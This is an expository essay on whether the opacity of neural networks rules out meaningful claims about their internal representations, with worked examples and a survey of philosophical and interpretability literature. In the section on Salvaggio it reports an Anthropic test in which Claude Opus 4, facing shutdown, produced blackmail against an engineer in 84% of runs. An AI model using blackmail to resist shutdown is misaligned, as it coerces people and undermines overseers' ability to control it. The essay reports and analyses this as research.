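# Whether the opacity of neural networks prevents meaningful claims about their internal representations

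## What is a black box about a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small multiplications and additions. Its behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Neural networks recognise faces, translate between languages and, as large language models, produce text in reply to almost any request. Engineers and critics call them black boxes, a term for any device whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings are hidden. Some people conclude that nobody can say anything meaningful about what a network represents inside, such as whether it keeps track of the pieces on a chessboard while it produces a list of moves. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what is hidden and from whom.

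### How a network computes

The basic unit is the neuron, named by loose analogy with nerve cells. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

A neuron with two inputs might have weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.1. For the inputs 1.0 and 0.6, the sum is 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.6. Because the sum is positive, the neuron outputs it unchanged, and this output is called its activation. If the second input rises to 2.0, the sum drops to −0.1 and the activation is zero. The weights are part of the network and stay the same in both cases, while the activation is computed anew for each input.

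Engineers arrange neurons in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as input. The weights start out random and training adjusts them, so nobody chooses them by hand. Suppose the right answer for the inputs 1.0 and 0.6 had been 1.0, so that the neuron fell short by 0.4. The training procedure calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. With a step size of 0.1, one step changes the weights to 0.84 and −0.476 and the bias to 0.14, and the neuron now outputs about 0.69. Training a large network means repeating this step an enormous number of times, usually on small random batches of examples.

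Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists using a mechanism called attention, which mixes in information from the lists of other tokens, and a block of ordinary neurons, which processes each list separately. The network uses the final list to compute a score for every possible next token. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No single step is much harder than the arithmetic of the two-input neuron, but a large model has billions of weights.

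### Access without understanding

A trained network is stored as a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can inspect all of these numbers. They can also copy the file, run it and record every activation. If they run the same text again, they get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If the program picks tokens at random, they can fix the random numbers in advance. They can also change a single activation halfway through a run and see what happens to the output.

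In the talk *AI3SD Video: Interpreting opacity*, the philosopher William McNeill (2022) said that "we know everything that goes on within artificial neural networks" and found it puzzling that the people who design them call them opaque. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers the term "glass box". He explained in the Harvard interview *‘A beautiful puzzle’* that researchers can see all the weights and the geometry, but "we just don't know what it means yet".

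The small neuron above shows how both things can be true. We know everything about its arithmetic, including its weights of 0.8 and −0.5, but we don't know what it is for. If its inputs were income and debt, it might be scoring a loan application. If they were the brightness of two neighbouring points in a picture, it might be detecting an edge. Labels on the inputs would settle the question here, but the inputs to a neuron deep inside a large network are the activations of other neurons, which have no labels. The physicist Steven Weinberg made a similar point about water, in a passage quoted in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and someone would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it.

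This lack of understanding is easy to confuse with secrecy, because many companies keep their models' weights and training data private. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in algorithms. Companies and governments conceal some systems on purpose, some systems are unreadable to people without technical training, and others are opaque even to experts with full access, because a procedure that optimises over a vast number of quantities at once does not follow steps that suit human reasoning. A person using a commercial chatbot may well face all three. Publishing the weights would end the concealment, and technical training would help people read the code, but the mismatch with human reasoning would remain. Anyone can already download the weights of some models, and that access has not by itself shown how those models arrive at their answers.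 Only the mismatch bears on whether claims about what is inside a network can be meaningful. Secrecy limits who can investigate, which matters a great deal politically, but it does not determine what an investigator with access could find.

### Definitions of opacity

Much of the philosophical discussion goes back to Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations in science. He defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque to them if their nature makes such complete knowledge impossible. What counts as relevant varies with the process and the person. For example, one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. Because opacity is relative to a person, a process can be opaque to one investigator and not to another.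 Not knowing even one relevant element is enough to make the process opaque to that person.

Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to current language models. Neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind an output in real time, and it is far from obvious that they always could afterwards. The point about real time is probably the weaker half of this claim. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* points out that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, yet a programmer can still read the log when it has finished. The obstacle is the number of steps, because checking them one by one could take longer than a human life, and someone who finished might still not know how the steps together produced the result.

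Creel proposes asking which kind of transparency a system lacks. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and the data. A system can have any one of these without the others. For example, when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, reading the code will not reveal the fault. Creel noted that someone with a neural network's weights and an input image could in principle trace every neuron's response up to the final classification, at least in a smaller network. This tracing would not reveal the learned algorithm, so neural networks lack functional transparency.

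In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) investigated where the opacity comes from, first distinguishing two kinds. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot, in general, say why a given input leads to a given output. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot, in general, say how the training data produced its weights. A doctor can explain a diagnosis in either way, by saying that a patch on the scan looks like a tumour or that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

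Writers have blamed at least five properties of neural networks for their opacity. Søgaard tested each property by adding it to a model that everybody considers transparent and asking whether the model became opaque. His transparent models were small decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, and small Naive Bayes classifiers, which weigh separate pieces of evidence such as the words in a review.

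| Property | Meaning | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters (weights and biases) | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values vary smoothly, not in discrete steps | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs do not simply scale with inputs (ReLU is an example) | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Inner values have no meaning fixed in advance | No | No |
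| Incrementality | Training proceeds batch by batch | No | Yes, unless the order of the data provably makes no difference |

Size is a source of opacity because even the most interpretable model becomes unreadable once it is large enough. We can explain a verdict on a short film review by listing the eight positive words that outweigh the four negative ones. For a very long text, the list of relevant words is too long to hold in short-term memory, and a decision tree with a million nested conditions is just as hard to follow. Yet each number in a huge Naive Bayes model is still a simple statistic of the training data, so size does not cause training-opacity.

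The incremental process of training has no bearing on how hard the finished network is to understand. Even a network with only two weights is the product of thousands of small adjustments, each of which depended on where the previous one had left the weights, and normally nobody records their order. But a random draw could, with tiny probability, yield exactly the same weights without any training, and the two networks would be equally opaque at inference.

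The remaining three properties fail the test because small models can have them and still be readable. Søgaard chained two ReLU-style threshold rules and showed that the result has just three cases: *x* up to 15, 4*x* + 3 from 15 to 30, and 12*x* + 19 above 30. He compared inner values without a fixed meaning to the use of mass as shorthand for volume times density in a calculation of momentum. Such a compound becomes hard to understand only when it combines too many variables, which is again a problem of size.

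One may object that real networks have most of these properties at once, and that the combination could be worse than any single property. Søgaard replied that some methods, such as small random forests trained batch by batch, combine several of the properties and remain readable, and that he had found no example in the literature of a small model that was inference-opaque. He offered the claim that size is the only source of this opacity as a bold empirical hypothesis and conceded that he had no proof. The test also leaves open whether size makes understanding impossible or only laborious.

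Søgaard's pair resembles an earlier distinction by the philosopher Florian Boge. Boge's how-opacity concerns how a network changes in response to data, and his what-opacity concerns what it has learned as a result. Boge considered what-opacity unique to deep networks. If Søgaard is right about size, at least inference-opacity is not unique to them, since a sufficiently large decision tree has it too. A 2025 analysis by Raleigh and Knoks cites Creel, Boge and Søgaard alongside experimental studies of how transformers carry out tasks such as addition.

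### What insiders mean, and an objection

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be concerned. Amodei meant that engineers know the architecture, the training procedure and every weight, but do not understand the inner workings of the connected neurons, or in Creel's terms the algorithm that training has produced.

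In *The Black Box Myth*, the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2025) quoted the essay to argue that talk of black boxes hides how much people do know. He accepted Amodei's statement as accurate in its context, but held that the industry also uses the phrase "black box" to make its products seem mysterious, even sublime. In his view, what remains opaque is how a model derives specific correlations from vast training data. Companies choose to hide much of what the public cannot see, including the instructions they add to every conversation and the data they train on. His main example is a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job, emails about a plan to shut it down, and compromising information about the engineer responsible. The model produced blackmail in 84% of cases. Salvaggio saw no mystery in this, because the prompt had left only blackmail or acceptance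 of the shutdown, and the model continued the text according to statistical patterns.

The complaint about secrecy seems right, and it relies on the same distinction that Burrell made. The explanation of the blackmail is less convincing. "It followed statistical patterns" is equally true of the 84% of runs that ended in blackmail and the 16% that did not, so it cannot explain the difference. Salvaggio also stated flatly that the model made no moral inference. That may well be correct, but it is a claim about what went on inside the network, and if opacity rules out such claims, it rules out denials as well as assertions.

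### The argument under test

Set out in premises, the inference from opacity runs as follows.

1. Neural networks are opaque.
2. What is opaque supports no meaningful claims about its inside.
3. Therefore nobody can make meaningful claims about the inside of neural networks.

A meaningful claim here is one definite enough for evidence to count for or against it. The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people would dispute that large networks are opaque in the senses that Humphreys and Søgaard defined. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which neither definition implies. On Humphreys's definition, a process is still opaque to a person who knows nine tenths of the relevant elements, and that person can presumably say quite a lot about it. Søgaard's definition concerns what experts can tell in general and by inspection, so they might still discover by experiment why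 a network gave a particular output. If "opaque" meant impossible to investigate, the second premise would be more plausible, but the first would be false, since anyone with the file can read, copy and rerun the whole network.

A defender of the second premise need not rely on this ambiguity. Partial knowledge of a network might be useless, like nine digits of a ten-digit code. In earlier work that Creel discusses, Humphreys described computations made up of many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description", a phrase he took from the vision scientist David Marr. If a network's computation is of this kind, any account shorter than the computation leaves out something that matters. Humphreys advised scientists to stop insisting on transparency where opacity cannot be removed, and to improve their models by trial and error. Creel thought this advice premature. It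 was also advice about method, and does not imply that nothing meaningful can be said. To support that stronger claim, a defender would have to show that partial knowledge of a neural network is either unobtainable or worthless.

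## What would make an activation a representation?

Suppose a language model has learned to label film reviews as positive or negative, and a researcher is looking for a direction in its activations that tracks the label. A direction is a set of weights, one for each activation, used to add the activations up into a single number. For example, activations of 0.5, 2.0 and −1.0 and a direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0) give 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2.0 + 0 × (−1.0) = 1.9. The researcher finds a direction for which this number tends to be high for positive reviews and low for negative ones, and claims that the model represents sentiment.

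The announcement is meaningful only if the direction could behave in some way that would make the researcher withdraw it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains networks by their internal parts and causal roles, as requiring falsifiable explanations. In everyday usage, machine learning engineers call almost any intermediate activation a representation, and in that sense the researcher could not be wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that a theory of mind built on this usage is "an utterly vacuous outlook".

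### Claims of different strength

"The model represents sentiment" can be a modest claim or an ambitious one. The table below sorts claims about the inside of a network from weakest to strongest. The ordering is for convenience and is not an established taxonomy.

| Claim | In the review model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | The direction's value indicates whether a review is positive | On new reviews, the value predicts the label no better than chance |
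| The network uses the information | The model relies on the value when it labels a review | Changing the value leaves the labels as they were |
| A state has content and can misrepresent | The value stands for positive sentiment and is wrong about some sarcastic reviews | The value follows something else, such as exclamation marks |
| Researchers know the whole mechanism | They can trace how the words set the value and how the value sets the label | Their account predicts the wrong activations along the way |
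| The account leaves nothing out | The model has no other route from review to label | A single review gets its label without the direction |

All five claims are meaningful in the sense that evidence could count against them, but some need more support than others. Evidence for a weak claim is not enough to support a stronger one, because information can be present without being used. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, although nobody navigates by that information. The completeness claim in the last row is especially hard to support, because a single counterexample refutes it and no finite number of tests can prove it. Someone who says that networks are too opaque for meaningful claims may well be thinking of this last claim, but we can infer little from its difficulty about the first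 two.

### Conditions for representation

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that has causal effects, from its content, what it is about. In the review model, the direction is the vehicle and positive sentiment is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" for both, which blurs what a model represents with where it represents it.

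In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

Information here means mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all reviews are positive, someone who has not read a review has one bit of uncertainty about its label, as with a coin toss. Suppose the direction's value is high for 95% of positive reviews and low for 95% of negative ones. Knowing the value then leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the value carries about 0.71 bits of information. If the value matched the label for only half the reviews of each kind, it would carry no information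 and fail the condition. Harding applies the condition to the activations for all inputs taken together, because we cannot learn anything from a single value, such as 1.9, without knowing how values vary across reviews.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, we remove that information and leave everything else unchanged. If the model was using it, its performance should get worse in a way that fits the property. Harding gives a referee's example, in which a model must predict the verb after "the man with the children". If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the model should go from near certainty about "is" to an even split between "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" might also be a mistake, but it would not show that the model had been using grammatical number. In the review model, the labels should move towards chance while the model's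 grammar stays intact. If the intervention turns all of its output into gibberish, we have probably damaged something else.

Testing for misrepresentation requires a review that the model mislabels. Suppose it labels "Two hours I will always treasure, chiefly for the nap" as positive, and the direction has a high value. We lower the value to where it usually lies for hostile reviews. If the label changes to negative, the direction was misrepresenting this review. Otherwise, the mistake came from somewhere else. Misrepresentation differs from having no representation of sentiment, because a direction that carries no information about sentiment cannot be wrong about it.

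Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. In her view, how large an effect must be before we call something a representation depends on what we want to explain. This makes the boundary vague, but we can measure the effects just as well.

Yetman's own proposal is close to Harding's. A state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman regards these conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. Harding ties a representation to a particular task, but Yetman wants it to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps with a trip between any two points in the city. By this standard, the direction should also matter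 when the model summarises a review or drafts a reply to its writer.

Yetman drops the misrepresentation condition. A map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly still works for a driver who stays on the highways, while someone who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost. Accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success. This is true, but it does little damage to Harding's condition, because the faulty map still misrepresents the side streets whether or not anyone drives down them, and Harding already allows that misrepresentation does not always worsen performance.

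Testing whether a model has representations at all also requires a serious alternative explanation of its behaviour. Yetman's alternative is the look-up table, a stored list that pairs inputs with outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no answer for 13 × 12. In an experiment that Yetman discusses, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it for names from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers in 34% of cases. When they changed all the codes systematically, so that the pairs were unfamiliar but the relations between the colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. With randomly shuffled pairs, it was 13%. Memorised pairs would not explain the 36%. Yetman concludes that a representation of the colour space is the more natural explanation, but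 grants that such tests are suggestive rather than decisive.

A critic could reply that the model uses a more flexible table that sorts similar inputs into the same bucket. Yetman answers that the buckets themselves represent what the inputs have in common. This may be right, but the more kinds of mechanism we count as representational, the less we say about a model when we call it representational.

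### Conditions for belief

A state must meet stricter requirements to count as a belief than to count as a representation of some property. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for a state that tags sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model uses to produce its output. Economists and decision theorists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. A language model cannot receive the winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about them, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking at activations instead. They set out four conditions, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

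The review model can illustrate them if we read the direction's value as a tag on the sentence "The writer liked this".

| Condition | The direction would pass if | It would fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its value is right for reviews whose verdict nobody would dispute | It is wrong about many plainly worded reviews |
| Coherence | "I liked it" and "I did not like it" get opposite values, and rewording changes little | The word "liked" raises the value in both sentences |
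| Uniformity | The same direction works across different subjects | It works for films and fails for hotels |
| Use | Lowering the value makes the model advise a user against the film | The advice stays the same |

The failure described in the coherence row has occurred in practice. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes were highly accurate on their data, which contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is not enough, because the property "most Westerners believe it" can be about as consistent as truth.

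The sentiment direction could meet all of Harding's conditions for representing sentiment and still not be a general representation of belief, because it would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement. They want one way of reading off truth that works for cities, numbers and people alike, and the sentiment direction can't be used to determine whether Paris is in France. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they require uniformity partly for the investigator's benefit. A model might track truth with a different code for each subject. They would grant that it has beliefs in some sense, but a representation that we cannot find or read systematically would not be useful to us. What counts as uniform can also change as methods improve.

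### What fixes the content

Even if the direction passes every test for information and use, it may still be unclear why it represents positive sentiment and not, say, the presence of approving words, since the two nearly always occur together. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) trace this difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. If a brain state usually occurs when we see a dog, but a horse in poor light also triggers it, a purely causal theory gives us no way to decide whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and is always right. Landau and Keren conclude that correlations alone cannot determine what a model represents, and that similar activation patterns in different models do not show that the models represent the same reality.

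According to teleosemantics, an influential theory developed by Ruth Millikan and others, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because of its history. If evolution kept a state because it was useful in dealing with dogs, the state is wrong when a horse triggers it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that the theory also requires later processes to use the state in the right way. The theory explains what states in an already organised system are about, but not how a system first comes to have representations.

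In Donald Davidson's Swampman story, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate has no evolutionary history, so on classical teleosemantics its brain states are about nothing. Similarly, a random draw could in principle give one neural network exactly the weights that training gave another. Every probe and intervention would give the same results for both networks, yet on this theory only the trained one would represent anything.

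Nicholas Shea's theory, which Landau and Keren favour for language models, has a looser requirement about history. It allows learning as well as evolution to supply functions, so Swampman would acquire representations once he had begun to learn from his successes and failures, and trained networks could have them too. This raises the question of which training counts, since, as Harding observes, developers usually train a model on one objective and then tune it on another. The direction's content might be that approving words are likely to follow, if it got its function from next-word prediction, or that the writer liked the film, if it got its function from tuning on labelled reviews.

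On this view, there is a fact to discover, but it lies partly outside the network, so someone who has the weights but no record of the training lacks part of the evidence. On rival theories, more of the answer can be found by studying the network itself. Conceptual role theories hold that a state's content depends on how it interacts with other states in the system, though Harding notes that these theories may need an addition if the states are to be about the world and not only about text. Williams and colleagues describe another family of theories, on which internal states represent things by matching their structure. A set of activations would represent colours because the distances between them mirror the distances between shades, much as distances on a map mirror those in a city.

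### Is there a fact to discover?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold the most straightforwardly realist position. They argue that a network that has learned to generalise contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over learned representations. For them, an interpretation is right to the extent that its steps, and not just its outputs, match the network's. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which of these is the real one, and a division that helps us control a model's outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception. To be acceptable, a division still has to support successful predictions and interventions.

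Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) helps to explain how both attitudes can seem reasonable. For Dennett, a pattern is real, roughly, if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item, even if the description gets some items wrong. The rule "the model labels a review positive when activation along the direction is high" replaces billions of multiplications with one number. If it predicts 95% of the labels, it captures a real pattern. A longer rule with an exception for sarcasm might predict 98%. Dennett would not insist that only one rule is correct, since they balance brevity and precision differently. Either rule could still be false, as it would be if the direction did not predict the labels.

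Dennett's intentional stance also makes belief less dependent on representation, since we attribute beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a similar view and notes that an explicit internal representation might then be sufficient for belief but not necessary. On this view, failing to find a truth direction in a model would not show that the model has no beliefs.

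Deflationists go further and treat content as something the observer adds. Frances Egan, one of the best-known deflationists, argues that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes, and that talk of content is a gloss connecting this function to the task we care about. *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) criticises deep-learning researchers for tacitly adopting a strongly realist notion of representation. More recently, Kieval warned against concluding from the success of what engineers call representation learning that networks have representations in the philosopher's sense. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) endorses the warning and adds that giving activations a formal interpretation does not create content.

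If the deflationists are right, there are facts about how well the direction's value predicts the label and about what happens when we change it, but no further fact about whether the direction is really about sentiment. Deflationism removes only the third claim in the ordering, or turns it into a claim about which description is useful. It also has little to do with opacity. Philosophers can disagree about whether the metal strip in an old thermostat represents the temperature, even though we fully understand how the strip bends and closes a switch.

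Harding mentions a bleaker possibility, an error theory on which we are mistaken to think that models represent properties of language. We could then describe a model's arithmetic and which outputs follow which inputs, but no intermediate account in terms of represented properties would be true. This is closer than deflationism to what people mean when they call networks black boxes. But Harding points out that even debating the error theory requires an account of what representation would be. Given her conditions, the theory predicts that the candidates researchers propose will fail the tests, and we have to look inside the networks to find out whether they do.

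## Are neural networks too complex to understand?

Anyone who argues that opacity prevents meaningful claims about a network's representations must explain why partial knowledge of the network would be unobtainable or worthless. The usual explanation is complexity, which can mean several things. A network might have too many parts for a human mind to grasp, no true description much shorter than itself, or no shortcut through its computation. Even if it does contain a simple mechanism, finding it might take too long.

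### Size and human memory

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that interpretability researchers have two incompatible aims: to describe a huge model in detail, and to keep the description short enough for a person to grasp, ideally within short-term memory. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be roughly a billion times smaller than the model. Writing out the whole computation would not help because, as Lee points out in *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, no human would be satisfied with an explanation made up of billions or trillions of arithmetic operations.

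Søgaard also blamed size for making models unreadable. But our short-term memory only limits what we can learn by inspecting the weights ourselves. A computer can record activations for a million inputs and pick out the few neurons that changed. Similarly, nobody can hold the three billion letters of the human genome in mind, but geneticists know that a child who inherits a particular one-letter change from both parents will have sickle-cell disease. They could discover and test this without a description of the rest of the genome.

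### Incompressibility

A stronger argument relies on incompressibility rather than the limits of human memory. A file is incompressible if no description of it is shorter than the file itself, and most possible files are close to incompressible. There are 2ⁿ files of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ descriptions that are at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one file in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. If a trained network is as incompressible as a typical file, any short description of it leaves out nearly everything.

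Hendrycks and Hiscott give reasons to suspect that the opacity of neural networks does prevent meaningful claims about their internal representations. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, engineers could presumably replace its terabytes with a far smaller model. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Compressing a model's behavior into a short explanation also discards edge cases, the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer, and the dangers often lie in these cases. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, raised the related worry that the vast majority of a network's features might be so rare that researchers can never resolve them. He compared such features to dark matter.

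The counting argument applies to files drawn at random, but training does not draw weights at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that training data come from a world with regularities, and that a network can do well on new data only if it has picked up some of them. Regularities make compression possible. For example, an equation and a starting point can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions. Networks trained on randomised data may memorise them but never learn to generalise. We should therefore expect some compressible structure in any network that generalises.

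That does not guarantee that people could understand the structure. A zip file is compressed too, and it is no easier to understand than the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this is true.

Much of a language model may consist of arbitrary facts, such as names and dates, but this would not prevent us from discovering how the model organises them. An old telephone directory is similar. No paragraph can replace it, because the numbers follow no rule, but we can find a number if we know that the entries are in alphabetical order. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording instead look for a compact description in how a network learns.

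Hendrycks and Hiscott object to the goal of explaining a model part by part from the bottom up, not to all claims about its internals. They recommend studying representations spread across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without tracing molecules, and they report using this approach to make models more honest and harder to attack. Citing them in support of the black-box conclusion ignores this alternative.

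### Irreducible computation

Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues that training tends to produce computationally irreducible processes, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do faster than by running every step. To see what training does, he built systems much simpler than neural networks. One was a grid of black and white cells in which each position follows one of two rules that set its colour from the cells in the previous row. The goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and lasts exactly 50 rows. A program changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept every change that did not make the result worse.

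The program reached the goal easily, and different runs found different solutions. A few were simple, but most seemed to work by accident, through complicated behaviour that happened to last 50 rows. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by hand by placing the second rule at one well-chosen position, but the random search usually missed it. He compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The pattern of the stones has no deeper explanation, and he thinks there is usually no general account of why a trained network works. He also expects that requiring training to produce understandable systems would keep it from using the most powerful computations. *On AI "Black Boxes"* concludes that regulators should not expect perfect explainability.

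Irreducibility mainly makes it hard to predict what a system will do without running it, and we can run a neural network whenever we like. For example, we can find out how the review model labels a new review by giving it the review. An interpretation instead explains what the network's intermediate values represent. Wolfram's evidence that there is no mechanism also comes mostly from looking at pictures of the computation and finding them complicated. This is again inspection, which may not reveal a mechanism even if there is one.

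Wolfram acknowledges that every irreducible system contains what he calls pockets of computational reducibility, where shortcuts exist. The motion of individual gas molecules is extremely complicated, for example, but a simple law relates temperature, pressure and volume. However, he doubts that the pockets in a neural network will have anything to do with the information processing we care about.

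An online essay, *Deep neural networks are not opaque*, draws optimism from the comparison with gases. It summarises a book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, who look for the equivalents of temperature and pressure in neural networks. They study the statistics of all the networks that training could produce from different random starting weights. Their theory yields testable predictions, for instance that the size of the training steps should differ between layers and that networks too deep for their width behave chaotically. A commenter objected that this addresses a different kind of opacity. If a language model says that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, the theory does not help us tell from the weights whether the model is mistaken or pretending not to know the answer. The objection seems correct, and it illustrates Wolfram's doubt, since the theory offers shortcuts for understanding how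 networks learn in general but not what a particular network represents.

Expert opinion is divided. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is among the pessimists. In an October 2024 talk organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and quoted by the Spanish technology site Xataka, he said he did not think we would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although we could obtain some interesting clues. He put his hope in AI systems whose process for reaching an answer breaks down into interpretable parts. His remark is a forecast, so its weight depends on what the fundamental reasons are. Even if he is right, clues about what a network represents would still be meaningful claims.

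Xataka contrasts this with the view of Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, that networks are much easier to understand than people assumed. Cammarata suggests that current networks may be easier to interpret than early ones, whose design hampered learning in the deeper layers. He supports this with experiments on vision and language models, but it remains a hypothesis. If he is right, larger networks are not necessarily harder to understand.

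### The difficulty of finding circuits

Even if a network contains a simple mechanism, it can be hard to find. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task, and they usually want to find the smallest one that works. A network with only 100 neurons has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets of neurons. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

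Cleverer methods might not need to go through the list. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, investigated whether such methods can exist. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are stacks of layers of neurons and also a component of transformers. They asked, for example, whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network for a given input. They proved that many questions of this type are NP-hard. Roughly, a method that always answered them in reasonable time would also solve a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found such a method. Limiting the number of layers does not remove the difficulty. Many of the questions remain hard even if we accept a circuit close to the smallest size, or a method that is only probably right.

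Other questions turned out to be manageable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show how much depends on what we ask for. The network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. Component 1 copies *x*₂, and components 2 and 3 copy *x*₁. Components 4 and 5 give 1 if the inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and component 6 always gives 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components give 1, and 0 otherwise. Because the duplicates cancel out, the output always equals *x*₂.

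| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides giving the right output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit in the network is smaller | 1 |

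Adolfi and colleagues showed that we can find a quasi-minimal circuit quickly. We put the components in a fixed order and remove them from the end. The circuit works when we have removed nothing and fails when we have removed everything, so at some point removing one component must break it. We test the halfway point, keep the half in which the circuit goes from working to failing, and repeat. For a million components, this takes about 20 tests. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take a number of tests that grows with the square of the number of components, or about a trillion for a million components.

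Finding a quasi-minimal circuit shows us that a particular component is indispensable to that circuit, though many of the others may be unnecessary. We can also easily find neurons that respond to one set of pictures and not to another, because we only need to run the network once per picture and record each neuron's activation.

The hardness proofs concern the worst case. They imply that no fast method works on every network, assuming some widely held conjectures in computer science are true, but the networks on which a given method fails might be contrived. Planning the shortest round trip through a list of cities is also NP-hard, yet programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. Adolfi and colleagues anticipate this objection and note that current heuristics for finding circuits often disagree with each other or produce circuits that do not behave like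 the network, which they take as a sign that real networks are at least as hard as the theory suggests. These failures are suggestive, but they would also occur on easy problems if the methods were poor.

Testing a proposed circuit is much easier than finding the smallest one. To check whether components 2 and 4 suffice for a given input, we run them alone and compare their output with the full network's. A researcher can therefore make a precise, testable claim about a circuit without knowing whether a smaller one exists.

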